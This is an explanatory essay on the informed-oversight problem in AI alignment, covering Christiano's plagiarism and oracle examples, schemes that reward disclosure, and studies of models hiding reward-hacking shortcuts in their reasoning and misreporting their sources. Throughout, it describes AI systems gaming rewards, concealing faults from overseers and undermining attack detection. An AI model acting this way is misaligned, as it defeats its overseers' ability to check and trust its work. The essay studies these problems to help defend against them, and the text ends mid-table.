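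There is a respectable argument that it would. Let I_A be everything A knows when it chooses y, and I_B everything B knows when it marks y. Suppose B marks each output at its expected value, so that B(x, y) = E[U(x, y) | I_B]. A can't see the mark in advance, so it chooses the output with the highest mark it expects, E[B(x, y) | I_A]. If I_B contains everything in I_A, the law of iterated expectations gives

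E[B(x, y) | I_A] = E[U(x, y) | I_A].

The left side is A's forecast of its mark, and the right side is A's estimate of the output's actual quality. When they are equal for every y, an A that cares only about marks makes the same choices as one that cares about quality. Arbital's *Informed oversight* states the condition slightly differently, requiring B's mark to be an efficient estimate of U relative to A, which means that A can't predict which way the mark will be wrong.

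The argument fails if I_B leaves out something in I_A, which can happen even though B is more capable. While computing its output, A may come across facts that B never notices, because B starts from the finished output. B may be able to work out many things that A can't and still not know where this particular output came from.

B's marks can be right on average and still reward A for copying. Suppose that 10% of the polished essays B receives are copies, worth 0, and the rest are original work worth 0.9. B can't tell them apart, so it gives every polished essay their average value, 0.81. Plainer essays, which nobody copies, get the 0.7 they are worth. If A can write only plain essays, it gets 0.7 for writing one and 0.81 for copying a polished one, even though A can tell that the copy is worth 0.

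As copying spreads, B could respond by giving polished essays lower marks. Once copies made up more than about 22% of them, the mark would fall below 0.7 and A would do better to write its own essay. But B would then also give less than 0.7 to original essays worth 0.9, so anyone able to write one would have little reason to.

### Faults that are easier to commit than to detect

Plagiarism was also Christiano's example. A has to write an original critical analysis of some topic and may use a library for research. The designers don't want A to copy an analysis from one of the books, but the library is so large that B can look at only a small part of it while deciding on the reward.

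A can copy from a single book, but B has to rule out every book in the library to be certain that the analysis is original. If the library has a million books and B has time to check a thousand picked at random, B has a one in a thousand chance of finding the source. A capable B would instead start with books on the topic, or by authors who argue in a similar way, but A can make detection less likely by copying from an obscure book.

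*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates the problem with a system trained on human novels to write original ones. Even if the system is much less intelligent than the person judging its work, it could plagiarise. It might also rewrite the copied text using a simple scheme that defeats a text search, though a person comparing the two novels side by side would easily see the copying.

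The difficulty is that the judge doesn't know the title of one book. She has the taste, intelligence and time to read it, and could settle the matter in a few evenings if she knew the title, but without it her superior judgement doesn't help. Taylor and colleagues take from Christiano the general point that some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect, so an overseer needs more than intelligence. They add the example of a picture that may contain a hidden message, which even a more intelligent overseer has no effective way to detect.

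If A looks up its source while it works, developers can easily give B the title by showing B what A looked at. But A may instead have memorised the book in training, so that the text is spread through its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and there is no record of a lookup to show B. Christiano thought this case much harder. Arbital considers letting B observe A's whole thought process, which would give B access to A's information but require B to understand something about how A is built.

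B only needs to know what A knows about the quality of the output, which may be much less than how A works. Christiano's example of an easy case is linear regression, the standard method of fitting a straight line to data. Fitting the line by computer is far less work than choosing it by hand, yet the result probably contains no knowledge that its users lack. A large network trained on a library may contain such knowledge.

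### A toy model with exact costs

Christiano also gave a toy model that measures the effort of honest work, cheating and detection only by how many queries each makes to an oracle. The oracle is a black box that returns a fixed reply to each query. A version with 20-bit inputs shows how much the number of queries can differ among the three.

A receives a 20-bit string x and must produce a 200-bit string y for which the oracle's reply begins with x. The replies follow no pattern, so an honest A can only try one string after another. Each string has a 1 in 2^20 chance of working, so A needs about a million queries on average.

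Given x and any 160-bit string z, the oracle will also return a ready-made y that meets the requirement, so A can pick z at random and have its answer after one query. The designers value only strings that A found by searching, just as the library's owner values only analyses that A wrote, so U is 1 for those strings and 0 for ready-made ones.

B can confirm with one query that the reply to y begins with x, but honest and ready-made strings both pass. To show that A used the shortcut, B has to find the z that produces y among 2^160 candidates, or about 1.5 × 10^48. Even with a trillion times as many queries as an honest A, B would have less than one chance in 10^30 of finding it. Given the right z, B could prove the cheating with one more query.

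In this model, 160 bits of the right information would help B more than a trillionfold advantage in effort. Real libraries hold millions of books rather than 10^48, and a search engine can compare an essay with all of them in moments, so an overseer with good software may have no serious disadvantage in detecting word-for-word copying. The oracle model fits disguised copying better, where each comparison takes judgement and B can't run it on every book.

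Saunders takes rare audits with heavy penalties to an extreme, quoting Jeremy Bentham's 1789 argument for the principle. He makes the penalty inversely proportional to the chance of catching A. In the oracle model, where B tries one random z, that chance is 2^−160. With a penalty of 2 × 2^160, the expected penalty for cheating is 2, more than the reward of 1.

In theory this works for any nonzero chance of detection. It also requires A to understand the penalty without having experienced it, which Saunders lists among his assumptions. A system that learns only from the rewards it receives would have less than one chance in 10^36 of receiving the penalty in a trillion attempts, so it would learn that cheating goes unpunished. In the library, where B might catch one copy in a thousand, the system would receive the penalty often enough to learn something from it.

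Saunders also points out a side effect. Because its essay might resemble a book it has never read, an honest A may choose to analyse an obscure blog post that nobody has written about rather than a Shakespeare play, even if an essay on Shakespeare would be worth more. The same risk would also push A towards actions whose faults, if any, would be hard to find.

Another proposal, *informed oversight through an entropy maximization objective*, adds a reward for entropy, a measure of how widely A spreads its choices. B may rate many possible outputs as equally good, and if only a few of them are bad, A would do little harm by choosing evenly among them all.

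The bonus looks promising in the oracle model. For each x, about 2^180 strings pass B's check, and only 2^160 of them come from the shortcut. If A chose uniformly among all the passing strings, its entropy would be 180 bits, and it would produce a shortcut string about once in a million answers. If A always used the shortcut, its entropy would be at most 160 bits, so the bonus would favour honest search.

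Christiano objected that B has no way to measure the difference. The usual method is to train a second model to estimate how likely A is to produce each output. But that model can't distinguish good outputs from bad ones any more than B can, so it can't detect that A is producing only bad ones. Bad outputs also aren't always rare. If a good plan has to get every step right, while a plan with one subtle mistake can vary in all the other steps, most of the plans that look good may be bad.

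### Proofs of merit and proofs of fault

In both the library example and the oracle model, a single fact could prove to B that A had cheated, but no single fact could prove that it hadn't. The reverse is true of other tasks, and Arbital's entry gives an example of each kind.

Suppose A has to fill in part of a Sudoku grid, and the part is valuable only if it belongs to a complete solution. A solves the whole puzzle and submits a few rows. B is a better solver but can't tell whether the rows can be completed, because the puzzle has many solutions and most of the ones B finds won't match A's rows. If B therefore gives the same reward to all rows that break no rule, A has no reason to solve the puzzle, since it can write down digits that merely look compatible.

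A can clear this up by showing the rest of its solution. Checking a full grid is quick even when finding one is slow, so the full grid is a short proof of the answer's merit. A has a strong incentive to supply this proof, and B only needs to announce that it will give no reward without it.

For the opposite case, Arbital uses a one-way function O, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If the designers want a string y that equals O(111x) for some x, A can reveal x, and B can confirm it with one calculation. But if they want a string that does not equal O(111x) for any short x, A has no short proof that its string meets the requirement, even though x itself would be a short proof that a string violates it.

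Originality is like this second string. Naming one book is enough to show that an essay is a copy, but showing that it isn't would mean searching the whole library. Computer scientists make the same distinction between NP, the class of problems that have short proofs when the answer is yes, and co-NP, the class that have them when the answer is no.

A commenter on the Arbital entry points out that it is easy to get a system to reveal a short proof that its output is good, because the proof raises its reward. If only the output's faults have short proofs, the system has the evidence but would lower its reward by revealing it. Most realistic outputs have arguments for and against them, so the commenter asks how an overseer can draw out the negative ones. Christiano suggested training A to submit a report along with its output, but this raises the question of how to reward a system for explanations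 that count against its output.

Leike and colleagues hope that people can judge an outcome more easily than they can produce it. This is true of Sudoku, but only partly true of an original novel. A reader can judge the novel's style and plot more easily than she could write them, but she can't easily judge whether they are new. One piece of work can therefore be easy to grade in most respects and nearly impossible to grade in another.

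### How it differs from scalable oversight

Taylor and colleagues distinguish informed oversight from scalable oversight, which Amodei and colleagues set out in the same year. They describe scalable oversight as the problem of training with feedback that takes a lot of time or effort to give. If a person needs ten hours to judge a novel, she can't judge the hundred thousand novels that training might require. Developers then have to make good use of a few judgements, for instance by training a reward model on them.

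Informed oversight can be difficult even when feedback is easy to get, because the system is complex and may be deceptive. If the same reader had unlimited patience and judged every novel in full, she might still not learn that the system had copied one. A reward model trained on her verdicts would work faster but learn to make the same mistake. Solving scalable oversight in this narrow sense would apply her judgement to more cases without adding to what she knows about any of them.

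The line between information that is absent and information that is only hard to get is not perfectly sharp. A reader with unlimited time could detect plagiarism by comparing the novel with every other novel ever published. In practice, the distinction depends on whether a feasible amount of extra effort would change the verdict. It would for a long but honest report, but not for the oracle's ready-made strings. A disguised plagiarism might fall on either side.

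Many researchers now use "scalable oversight" more broadly, for the supervision of systems that are more capable than the people supervising them. In Christiano's problem, the overseer, B, is more capable than the system, so the difficulty he described would remain even if people never built anything more capable than themselves. A system more capable than its overseer would presumably make the difficulty worse, because the overseer would miss more.

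### Why Christiano thought the problem necessary

An original essay is not much to worry about by itself. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long debated alignment with Christiano, said he had never understood why it mattered that an AI could produce original art, and asked for an example with higher stakes.

Christiano offered an example about security. Someone wants an AI to protect her from attacks and rewards it when no attack seems to have taken place. Training then favours whatever leads her to conclude that she wasn't attacked. The AI can achieve that by protecting her or by undermining her ability to detect attacks. Watching everything it does may not help, because a stream of bits that looks harmless to her can do a lot of damage. As in the plagiarism example, two behaviours earn the same reward, and only the system has the information to tell them apart.

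Christiano's argument that a solution is necessary starts from reinforcement learning. A reward can give a system an incentive to behave well only if the reward reflects what the system knows about its own behaviour. Otherwise, training favours outputs that are bad in ways the overseer misses. He concluded that if nobody could design adequate rewards in practice, people probably couldn't train reinforcement learners to be reliably beneficial.

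Changing the training method doesn't obviously avoid the problem. Developers could train A to imitate a person who draws original pictures, rewarding A when a second network mistakes its pictures for hers. But a network that sees only pictures has the same trouble recognising a derivative one as B had. Giving it access to A's internals wouldn't help, because it could then immediately identify which pictures were A's. Taylor and colleagues mention a simpler failure of such training, in which the second network can judge grammar but not content, so A learns to write grammatical answers rather than correct ones.

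Developers could also try to infer what the person values by watching her work, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. But if they turn the result into a reward function for A's outputs, that function is another overseer with the same gaps in its information. Even if it reflects the value she places on originality, it still has to detect whether an output is original.

Christiano gave another reason why informed oversight matters, unrelated to reward. To make sure that a system never does something unacceptable, developers can search for situations in which it would and train it on those. To recognise unacceptable behaviour when they find it, they again need to know what the system knows about its actions. On this view, informed oversight matters for both inner and outer alignment, though how the problem divides between them is disputed.

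Christiano also hoped that a solution would stop A from earning high marks by exploiting B's biases, since such tricks might work only while B doesn't know how A arrived at the output. If B learned that A had chosen a phrase because it makes B careless, B could be on its guard. This is plausible when B is much more capable than A, as he assumed, but some biases survive a warning, just as a person who knows that a picture is an optical illusion still sees the illusion.

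Christiano later noted that informed oversight no longer seemed to him the most serious problem. He was ranking it against other problems, which does not weaken the argument that informed oversight is necessary.

### Rejecting what the overseer does not understand

Dai's more direct challenge was to ask why B doesn't just give a low mark to any action whose reason it can't see. A would then learn to propose only actions that B understands. A's performance couldn't rise above B's, but that should be acceptable under iterated amplification, because the next overseer will be more capable and understand more.

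Christiano answered that some actions work even though it is very hard to find out why, and that intelligent behaviour probably depends on many of them. Doctors, for example, prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and a rule against unexplained treatments would have kept it from their patients. An overseer that follows Dai's rule has to give up every such action. By the time a later overseer understands one of these actions, newer systems will have found others that are even harder to explain.

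The rule makes the aligned system less competitive. An aligned system is competitive if it is about as capable as one trained without regard to alignment. Saunders explains in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* that Christiano's approach aims only for an agent as capable as some known unaligned algorithm, not one that outperforms its rivals or never makes a dangerous mistake. A rule that leaves the agent much less capable than that algorithm therefore defeats the aim of the approach, and developers who ignored the rule would have more capable systems.

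Dai then asked why B couldn't accept an action based on its track record. B may not know why the action works but can see that it does, just as doctors could see that aspirin relieved pain. Christiano replied that this brings back the original problem. The record shows that the action looked good afterwards, but A may know why it wasn't good. A trial can show that a drug works even if no one knows why, because the drug can't influence how researchers measure pain. An AI that is rewarded whenever no attack is discovered may well be able to influence whether attacks are discovered.

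He also doubted that B could apply Dai's rule at all, since B understands nearly every action only partly, foreseeing some of its consequences but not others. In the library example, B fully understands the copied essay and has no unexplained step to object to. If it rejected everything that might be a copy, it would have to reject every essay.

Perhaps B could ask how much it would approve of the action if the idea had been its own. Dai conceded that B would sometimes approve a bad action, but argued that it would make the same mistakes if it took all the decisions itself. Christiano replied that such mistakes are less likely when B comes up with the actions. B then normally knows why an action should work, and only bad luck would lead it to one that is bad but looks good. Training searches a huge number of possible actions and keeps those that B approves of, so it can find such actions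 without luck.

Dai's rule of refusing to act on unexplained advice remains sensible where a mistake would be disastrous and a weaker system would do. Christiano's objection is strongest where developers compete. He once illustrated it with an AI that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an argument from physics that people cannot understand. They can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse it and give up a large range of things the AI could have done for them.

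Dai also wondered whether B's disadvantage was one of memory. A has learned from all its training data, while B judges each output with fixed knowledge, so perhaps B should have the training data too. Christiano agreed that access to this data is one reason the problem may be solvable. But B might not learn the same things from the data as a network that training has repeatedly adjusted to it.

His later *Towards formalizing universality* tries to define exactly what B would have to achieve. It considers a program that searches for simple rules that correctly label a set of pictures, then applies the best one to a new picture. The rule may respond to a certain curve that usually appears in pictures of dogs. Nobody has explained why the rule works, but its success on the first set is good evidence that it will work on the new picture. An overseer that ignored the rule would have less information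 about the new picture than the program. The overseer therefore has to take into account everything such a rule implies, even if it would never have found the rule itself.

Christiano defines being better informed from the standpoint of an observer with expectations E. Let E¹ be the overseer's expectations and E² the system's. The overseer's beliefs dominate the system's if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitable piece of information Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

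E[X | Φ(E¹, E²)] = E[E¹[X] | Φ(E¹, E²)].

So if the observer learns that the overseer expects X to be 3 and the system expects it to be 8, she expects 3. Nothing she could learn about the system's beliefs would make her prefer its estimate to the overseer's.

An overseer like this would close the gap in the original argument. Suppose it gives each output a reward equal to the value it expects the output to have, and A chooses y₁ over y₂ because y₁ earns more. The overseer then expects y₁ to be better, and so does the observer, who defers to the overseer. By seeking reward, A has chosen the output the observer would have chosen. If A had copied y₁ from a book, the overseer would have known about the book and given y₁ a lower reward.

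The definition is relative to the observer, so an overseer that satisfies one person may not satisfy another who knows something the overseer doesn't. It also depends on what it means for a program to believe something, which Christiano left informal. For example, someone has to decide when a network that has memorised a novel counts as knowing that its own story is a copy. Christiano considered several designs for such an overseer, including debates between AI systems judged by a human and tools for inspecting a network's internals, and thought that none of the practical versions would meet the standard without further ideas.

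## Rewarding a system for explaining its answers

An overseer that can't tell where an answer came from could ask the system that produced it. In the library example, A would hand in its essay with a note on how it wrote it, and B would read both. But A has a reason to write an honest note only if honesty increases its reward, so the reward has to depend on the note as well as the essay.

### A bonus for information

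Christiano suggested that A choose an output and an explanation together, and that its reward be

B + λ·Info.

Here B is the overseer's rating of the output, Info measures how much the overseer learns about it from the explanation, and λ sets how much information counts relative to quality. Saunders writes in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that the hope was for A to produce good outputs and also reveal anything that bears on their rating.

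The trouble is that a good explanation can lower the rating. Suppose B reads the note before it rates the essay, and A has three options:

| What A does | B | Info | Reward at λ = 0.5 | Reward at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes an original essay | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Copies and conceals it | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Copies and names the book | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 1.20 |

The copied essay is more polished than anything A can write, so B prefers it as long as A hides the source. The note with the original essay gives B little information, because a copier could also claim to have written the essay unaided. If A names the book, the note is very informative, but B rates the essay much lower.

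Concealed copying earns 0.8 + 0.1λ and disclosed copying earns 0.2 + λ, so they are equal when λ is 2/3. A does best by copying secretly if λ is lower than that and openly if it is higher. Original work earns 0.6 + 0.1λ, which is always 0.2 less than concealed copying, so it is never A's best option.

A more sophisticated bonus formula wouldn't help if it still rewarded only disclosure. To get a system to disclose its copying, the bonus has to make disclosed copying at least as rewarding as concealed copying, which is already more rewarding than original work.

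Original work could be the best choice if an honest note about it scored higher than a copier's false one. If A could document its drafts and B scored that note 0.5 for information, this would happen for any λ between 0.5 and 0.8. But a copier can invent drafts too, so B would have to tell real drafts from fake ones, which is the problem the note was supposed to solve.

Developers would still prefer open copying to secret copying, since they can discard an essay they know is copied. But a high λ can reward A more for an output with an interesting fault than for a sound one, because the fault gives A something to reveal. Saunders describes both failures, in which A either picks outputs it can explain well, whether or not they are good, or picks outputs that look good and withholds the explanation.

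### Separate rewards for the answer and the explanation

The conflict arises because A's own reward falls when a candid note lowers B's rating. Developers could remove the conflict by training two parts of the system on different objectives. A writer would produce the essay and be rewarded according to B's rating, while an explainer would produce the note and receive only the reward for information. A lower rating would not reduce the explainer's reward, so the explainer would have no incentive to hide that an essay was copied.

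This works well in the example. If the explainer exposes a share q of copied essays, copying earns the writer an average of 0.8 − 0.6q. Original work earns 0.6, so it earns more than copying once the explainer exposes more than a third of the copies.

Training favours whichever copies the explainer misses, so the writer can learn to produce any type of copy that the explainer exposes less than a third of the time. The explainer also needs access to the writer's information. A separate network that receives only the finished essay is no better placed than B. If the explainer and the writer share a network, the explainer may have this access, but training the writer also changes the weights the explainer depends on.

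An explainer rewarded for information might also falsely accuse honest writers. B can check an accusation of copying by opening the book, so B need not reward false ones. Many other faults can't be proved so briefly, and for those B would reward any accusation that sounds revealing.

Google's models offer some evidence about what happens when developers do or don't keep the two rewards apart. A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it answers, and often mentions shortcuts it is taking, such as exploiting a flaw in the grading. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning too. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, the frequency of words associated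 with such shortcuts fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The model didn't take fewer shortcuts, since features of its solutions that usually indicate one became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. On that rough estimate, shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46, while those it did mention fell only from 89 to 80. The much larger fall in telltale words could mean that the model still mentioned most shortcuts but said less about them.

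The example predicts this direction when λ is zero, because disclosure lowers the reward and nothing compensates for it, so training favours concealment. The model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts at the end. The run was also small and didn't contribute to any released model, so the result doesn't show how far the effect would go in longer training.

In a comparable run without the visible reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty on the reasoning probably caused the fall. The result also suggests that rewarding only the answer needn't make the reasoning much less candid, even when one network writes both. Google gives the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

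Leaving the reasoning alone keeps it useful for finding shortcuts, but it limits how developers can respond to them. If they lower the reward every time the reasoning mentions a shortcut, they restore the system's incentive not to mention shortcuts. They can instead use the mentions to find and repair flaws in the grader.

Some models may be better than others at leaving things out of their written reasoning. Cheng points to CoTControl, a benchmark that measures how well models can control that reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on it than any model current in October 2026, but nobody knew this when Google released the model because the benchmark didn't exist yet. A model that can shape its reasoning on request could presumably also learn to do so in response to a penalty.

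### Paying once for each disclosure

Saunders proposes giving the overseer, B, a memory. B rates the output before reading its explanation, but can use all the earlier explanations it has read. The system earns the bonus only for information that B couldn't have worked out from what it already knew.

With the earlier numbers and λ at 0.5, the first time A copies and says how, it gets the full 0.8 for the essay, because B rates the essay before reading the note, and 0.5 for the note. The total is 1.3, compared with 0.85 for concealed copying and 0.65 for original work. The next time A tries the same trick, B recognises it and gives the essay 0.2, and the note adds nothing new. Original work then earns the most, unless A has another trick. Each trick stops working once A has explained it well enough, so in the long run A should run out of them.

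The plan depends on A maximizing only the reward for its current answer, so Saunders makes each answer a separate episode. A system that maximized its total reward over several answers would lose future reward by disclosing its trick. Over four essays, keeping the trick secret earns 4 × 0.85 = 3.40, while disclosing it and then writing three original essays earns 1.30 + 3 × 0.65 = 3.25. Each further essay adds 0.20 to the advantage of secrecy.

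The method also depends on what B learns from each note. If "I copied this from page 40 of a certain book" taught B to recognise only that book, A could collect a reward of 1.3 for each of the million books in the library. The note has to help B detect a whole class of copies, for instance by describing how A disguises the wording. Saunders suggests that B could do some of this generalising itself, by looking harder for similar tricks or by searching a record of A's computation for signs that accompanied the last one. He accepts that the method fails for any deception that nobody can explain in general terms.

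Two of his other caveats concern training. A gets a high reward for each kind of explanation only once, but reinforcement learning usually needs many rewarded attempts to establish a behaviour. A may also learn to carry out a trick long before it learns to explain it, since explaining can be harder. Until it learns to explain the trick, A would be misaligned and B would be unable to detect this.

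### A penalty scaled to the chance of detection

All these schemes try to make candour pay. Saunders's rare audits with heavy penalties make concealment cost more instead.

Suppose a copy is worth 1 if B misses it, and B catches one copy in 1,000. With a penalty of P, copying earns an average of

0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × P,

which is negative only if P is above 999. A smaller penalty would be enough to make A prefer original work to copying. In the example where a concealed copy rates 0.8 and an original essay 0.6, the penalty would have to be about 200.

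Saunders extends the idea from plagiarism to explanations in general. B would forbid an output if some explanation could show that it was worse than it looked. In a milder version, A submits a report with its output, and B forbids the output only if another explanation would make it look worse than the report does. A could then avoid the penalty by disclosing the output's flaws. Disclosing a copy would earn 0.2, hiding it would earn a negative reward on average, and original work would earn the most, 0.6. No bonus for disclosure could achieve that, because a bonus would leave the reward for concealed copying unchanged.

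B would look for a damaging explanation by drawing a hint at random and using it to check the output. For plagiarism, the hint could be a set of books, and for other faults it could be a few locations in a record of A's memory. Saunders also considers letting the hint be any string of text up to some length. Most such strings would be gibberish, which B could ignore, but he warns that a few might persuade B that a good output was forbidden.

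Wrongly punishing honest essays does more harm when penalties are large. If an honest essay earns 0.6 and the penalty is 999, punishing six honest essays in 10,000 cancels almost all of the average reward for honest work.

To stop A from favouring outputs whose faults are hard to find, Saunders would increase the penalty as the chance of catching the particular output falls. If B catches 1 in 10 copies of a famous book and 1 in 1,000 copies of an obscure one, penalties of 9 and 999 bring the average reward for both down to zero, so A gains nothing by choosing the obscure book. Saunders calls it unrealistic to expect B to know each of these chances. An estimate that is certain to be too low would still deter copying, but it would only partly remove A's preference for faults that are hard to find.

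The main objection, as in the oracle model, is that a system that learns only from its rewards cannot learn from a penalty it has never received. If B catches one copy in 1,000, a system that copies 100 essays has a 90% chance of never being penalized, in which case training has rewarded it for copying 100 times. After 1,000 copies, the chance is still 37%.

One penalty isn't enough to teach the system the average reward for copying either, because that average depends on how often the penalty comes. With a penalty of 999, the reward for copying has a variance of 999. The number of samples needed to estimate an average to within a standard error of ε is the variance divided by ε², so estimating the average reward to within a standard error of 0.1 takes about 100,000 copied essays. If B caught one copy in a million and raised the penalty to match, the same estimate would take about 100 million.

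Some training algorithms would cancel much of the effect of a large penalty. GRPO divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation, which grows with the penalty. Suppose each group has eight essays, four of them copies worth 1 and four of them original and worth 0.6, and B catches a copy in about one group in 250. The caught copy gets a score of about −2.65, whether the penalty is 999 or a million. In the other 249 groups, every copy gets +1 and every original essay gets −1, so training pushes strongly towards copying. Developers could leave out the division, but they would then have to handle rare penalties a thousand times larger than the usual rewards.

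Developers could also show the system prepared examples of copying, labeled with the correct average reward, so that it didn't have to wait for the penalty. But it might learn only that those ways of copying are bad, and developers can't prepare examples of tricks they haven't thought of. Unlike a simple reinforcement learner, a language model can read a description of the penalty. Whether that would deter it depends on whether it chooses its answers by calculating expected rewards, including those it has never experienced.

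### What it would take to know everything the system knows

*Towards formalizing universality* defines an overseer's beliefs as dominating A's if an observer would always defer to the overseer. Such an overseer therefore wouldn't need A's explanations. Applying this standard to a system requires first specifying what the system believes.

Christiano takes an overseer's answers to questions as its beliefs. He allows any reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to an arbitrary computation, C. If a chess program always sacrifices material in a certain position, an observer can assume it is trying to win and conclude that it believes the sacrifice works. She can also look at how a program's output depends on the facts. If a program returns 1 for the number 113,327 but would have returned 0 if the number had not been prime, in this sense it knows that 113,327 is prime.

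An overseer epistemically dominates a computation C if its beliefs dominate every set of beliefs that anyone could reasonably ascribe to C. No single overseer can do this for all computations, since there will always be a more sophisticated computation. Christiano therefore makes the overseer a function of C, written here as B[C]. The overseer may use more computing power when C is more complex, though ideally only slightly more than C itself uses. In practical versions it may also inspect C, for example by looking at a network's internal activity and training data. A method of building overseers is ascription universal if B[C] epistemically dominates C for every C.

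Such an overseer would know about a hidden flaw without A having to admit it. If C proposed a computer design with a secret way in for attackers, and the observer had reason to expect the attack to work, B[C] would know about it too.

The word "reasonable" is the least precise part of the definition. Christiano's guideline is that the ascription shouldn't do the hard work itself, but this is difficult to apply. A program that simulates a room atom by atom implicitly contains a great deal of information about the people in it. To credit the program with beliefs about those people, someone has to translate facts about atoms into facts about people, and that translation may be most of the work. One commenter objected that a computation's outputs don't determine its beliefs, since different beliefs combined with different errors of reasoning could produce the same outputs. Christiano replied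 that he doesn't need to find the true beliefs, because the overseer has to do at least as well as all the reasonable candidates. Adding arbitrary beliefs to the list doesn't make the overseer's task harder, because the difficult beliefs to match are those that C has done real work to get right.

The standard is relative to an observer, so the overseer must also know everything the observer knows, even a random number she has just thought of. Choosing an observer who knows less would avoid this, but an observer who knows no chemistry might trust an overseer that misses a chemical danger. Christiano thought a better definition would not depend on an observer and would probably require an account of justified belief. Philosophers have long sought such an account but have not produced one he could use.

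He worried most about computations that work although nobody can explain why. One example would be a program that forecasts the stock market by filling in an enormous table of numbers according to certain constraints and reading off one entry. The overseer can learn to trust that entry because its record is excellent. The other entries may also contain accurate information about the world, but nobody has labelled the rows and columns. To dominate the program, the overseer has to work out what the other entries mean, and whether to believe them, from little more than the success of the forecasts.

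Christiano's definition distinguishes understanding from imitation. Two computations can give identical answers, one by working them out and the other because someone wrote a lucky guess into it. An observer who knows how each arrived at its answers can trust only the first.

### Checking a system's account of its sources

Asking how an output would have changed if the facts had been different is also a practical way to check an explanation. Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) did this with research ideas in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*. They gave language models the titles and abstracts of eight machine learning papers and asked for an idea in four parts: a motivation, a core idea, an approach and a plan for testing it. They then removed one paper at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed when it reread the same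 idea word by word. The more the predictions changed, the more influence they attributed to the missing paper.

They also asked the models which papers they had drawn on. When asked after finishing, the models listed the paper with the highest influence score for 77.58% of the idea parts. An overseer that relied on these lists would therefore miss the most influential source for more than a fifth of the parts.

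A model could score fairly well by naming the same few papers every time, so Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison using the list for a different idea based on the same eight papers. These substituted lists included the most influential paper 52.97% of the time. The models' own lists scored about halfway between that baseline and 100%, so they contained information about the particular idea. When the researchers asked for sources during the writing instead, both scores were lower, at 71.89% for the models' own lists and 48.36% for the substituted ones.

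The model GLM-4 proposed an idea with "Indra Representation Hypothesis" in its title. One of its eight papers was about that hypothesis and received 82.73% of the influence score for the approach, but GLM-4 left it out and named three others, which together received 10.25%. Other mismatches are much less significant. For one idea by Nemotron 3 Nano, two papers scored 36.73% and 36.63%, and the model named the one with the lower score. This counted as a failure in the comparison.

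The influence scores also have problems. Even when Wang and colleagues shuffled the papers, whichever came first received between 21.7% and 34.5% of the influence, depending on the model, compared with an equal share of 12.5%. A model that leaves out the first paper may therefore sometimes describe the idea's origins more accurately than the score does. Human ratings don't provide a firm standard either. People's ratings of each paper's contribution had a correlation of 0.454 with the influence scores and only 0.360 with one another.

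Nobody rewarded these models for naming their sources or for hiding them, so the omissions show how inaccurate such reports can be even without an incentive to conceal. A reward for looking original could make them worse. Removing papers from the prompt would still give an overseer some protection, because it doesn't rely on what the model reports. But it works only for sources in the prompt, since deleting a paper doesn't remove what a model has memorised. Wang and colleagues mainly used papers that appeared after the models' release, to reduce the chance that the models had seen them in training.

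## Copied ideas that evaluators judge original

A model's list of its own sources is too unreliable to show whether it copied, so someone has to compare its work with earlier work. The closest real case to Christiano's library involves research proposals in natural language processing, the field that studies language models. In 2024, experts rated AI-written proposals as more novel than proposals by other experts. A few months later, a second group of experts searched for the sources of similar AI-written documents and found sources for about a quarter of them.

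### Proposals that experts rated as novel

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, paid 49 researchers to write one proposal each for a new way of prompting language models, for example to reduce bias or factual errors. An AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a matching proposal on the same topic for each human one. The agent looked up related papers, generated 4,000 short ideas per topic and removed near-duplicates, which left about 200. It expanded these into full proposals and ranked them in a tournament in which the model repeatedly chose the better of two.

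All the proposals followed one template, and a language model rewrote them in a uniform style. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the human proposals from the AI ones did no better than chance. Seventy-nine reviewers, who didn't know which were which, wrote 298 reviews. On a scale from 1 to 10, the AI proposals averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ones 4.84. The difference remained statistically significant when the researchers treated each proposal or each reviewer, rather than each review, as one data point.

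The human proposals weren't the writers' best ideas. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average the writers placed their idea in the top 43% of their past ideas. The reviewers also disagreed often. When the researchers split the reviewers into two halves and compared which proposals each half ranked near the top or bottom, the halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An average over hundreds of reviews can still detect a real difference in how novel the proposals looked.

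### Looking for the sources

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, told 13 experts to presume plagiarism and search for it in 50 AI-written documents. Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 of these, all new proposals, with code released by Si and colleagues. Another four were AI proposals that Si and colleagues had printed as examples, and the last ten were showcased papers by The AI Scientist, an automated research system. For the new proposals, the experts named topics they knew well, received five proposals on each topic and chose three to score.

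| Score | Meaning | Documents | Scores settled by source authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The method matches one or two earlier papers step for step | 9 | 7 |
| 4 | Much of the method combines two or three earlier works without credit | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | Decent similarity to earlier methods, but no exact match with a few papers | 16 | 4 |
| 2 | Very slight resemblance | 14 | 2 |
| 1 | Completely original | 2 | 0 |

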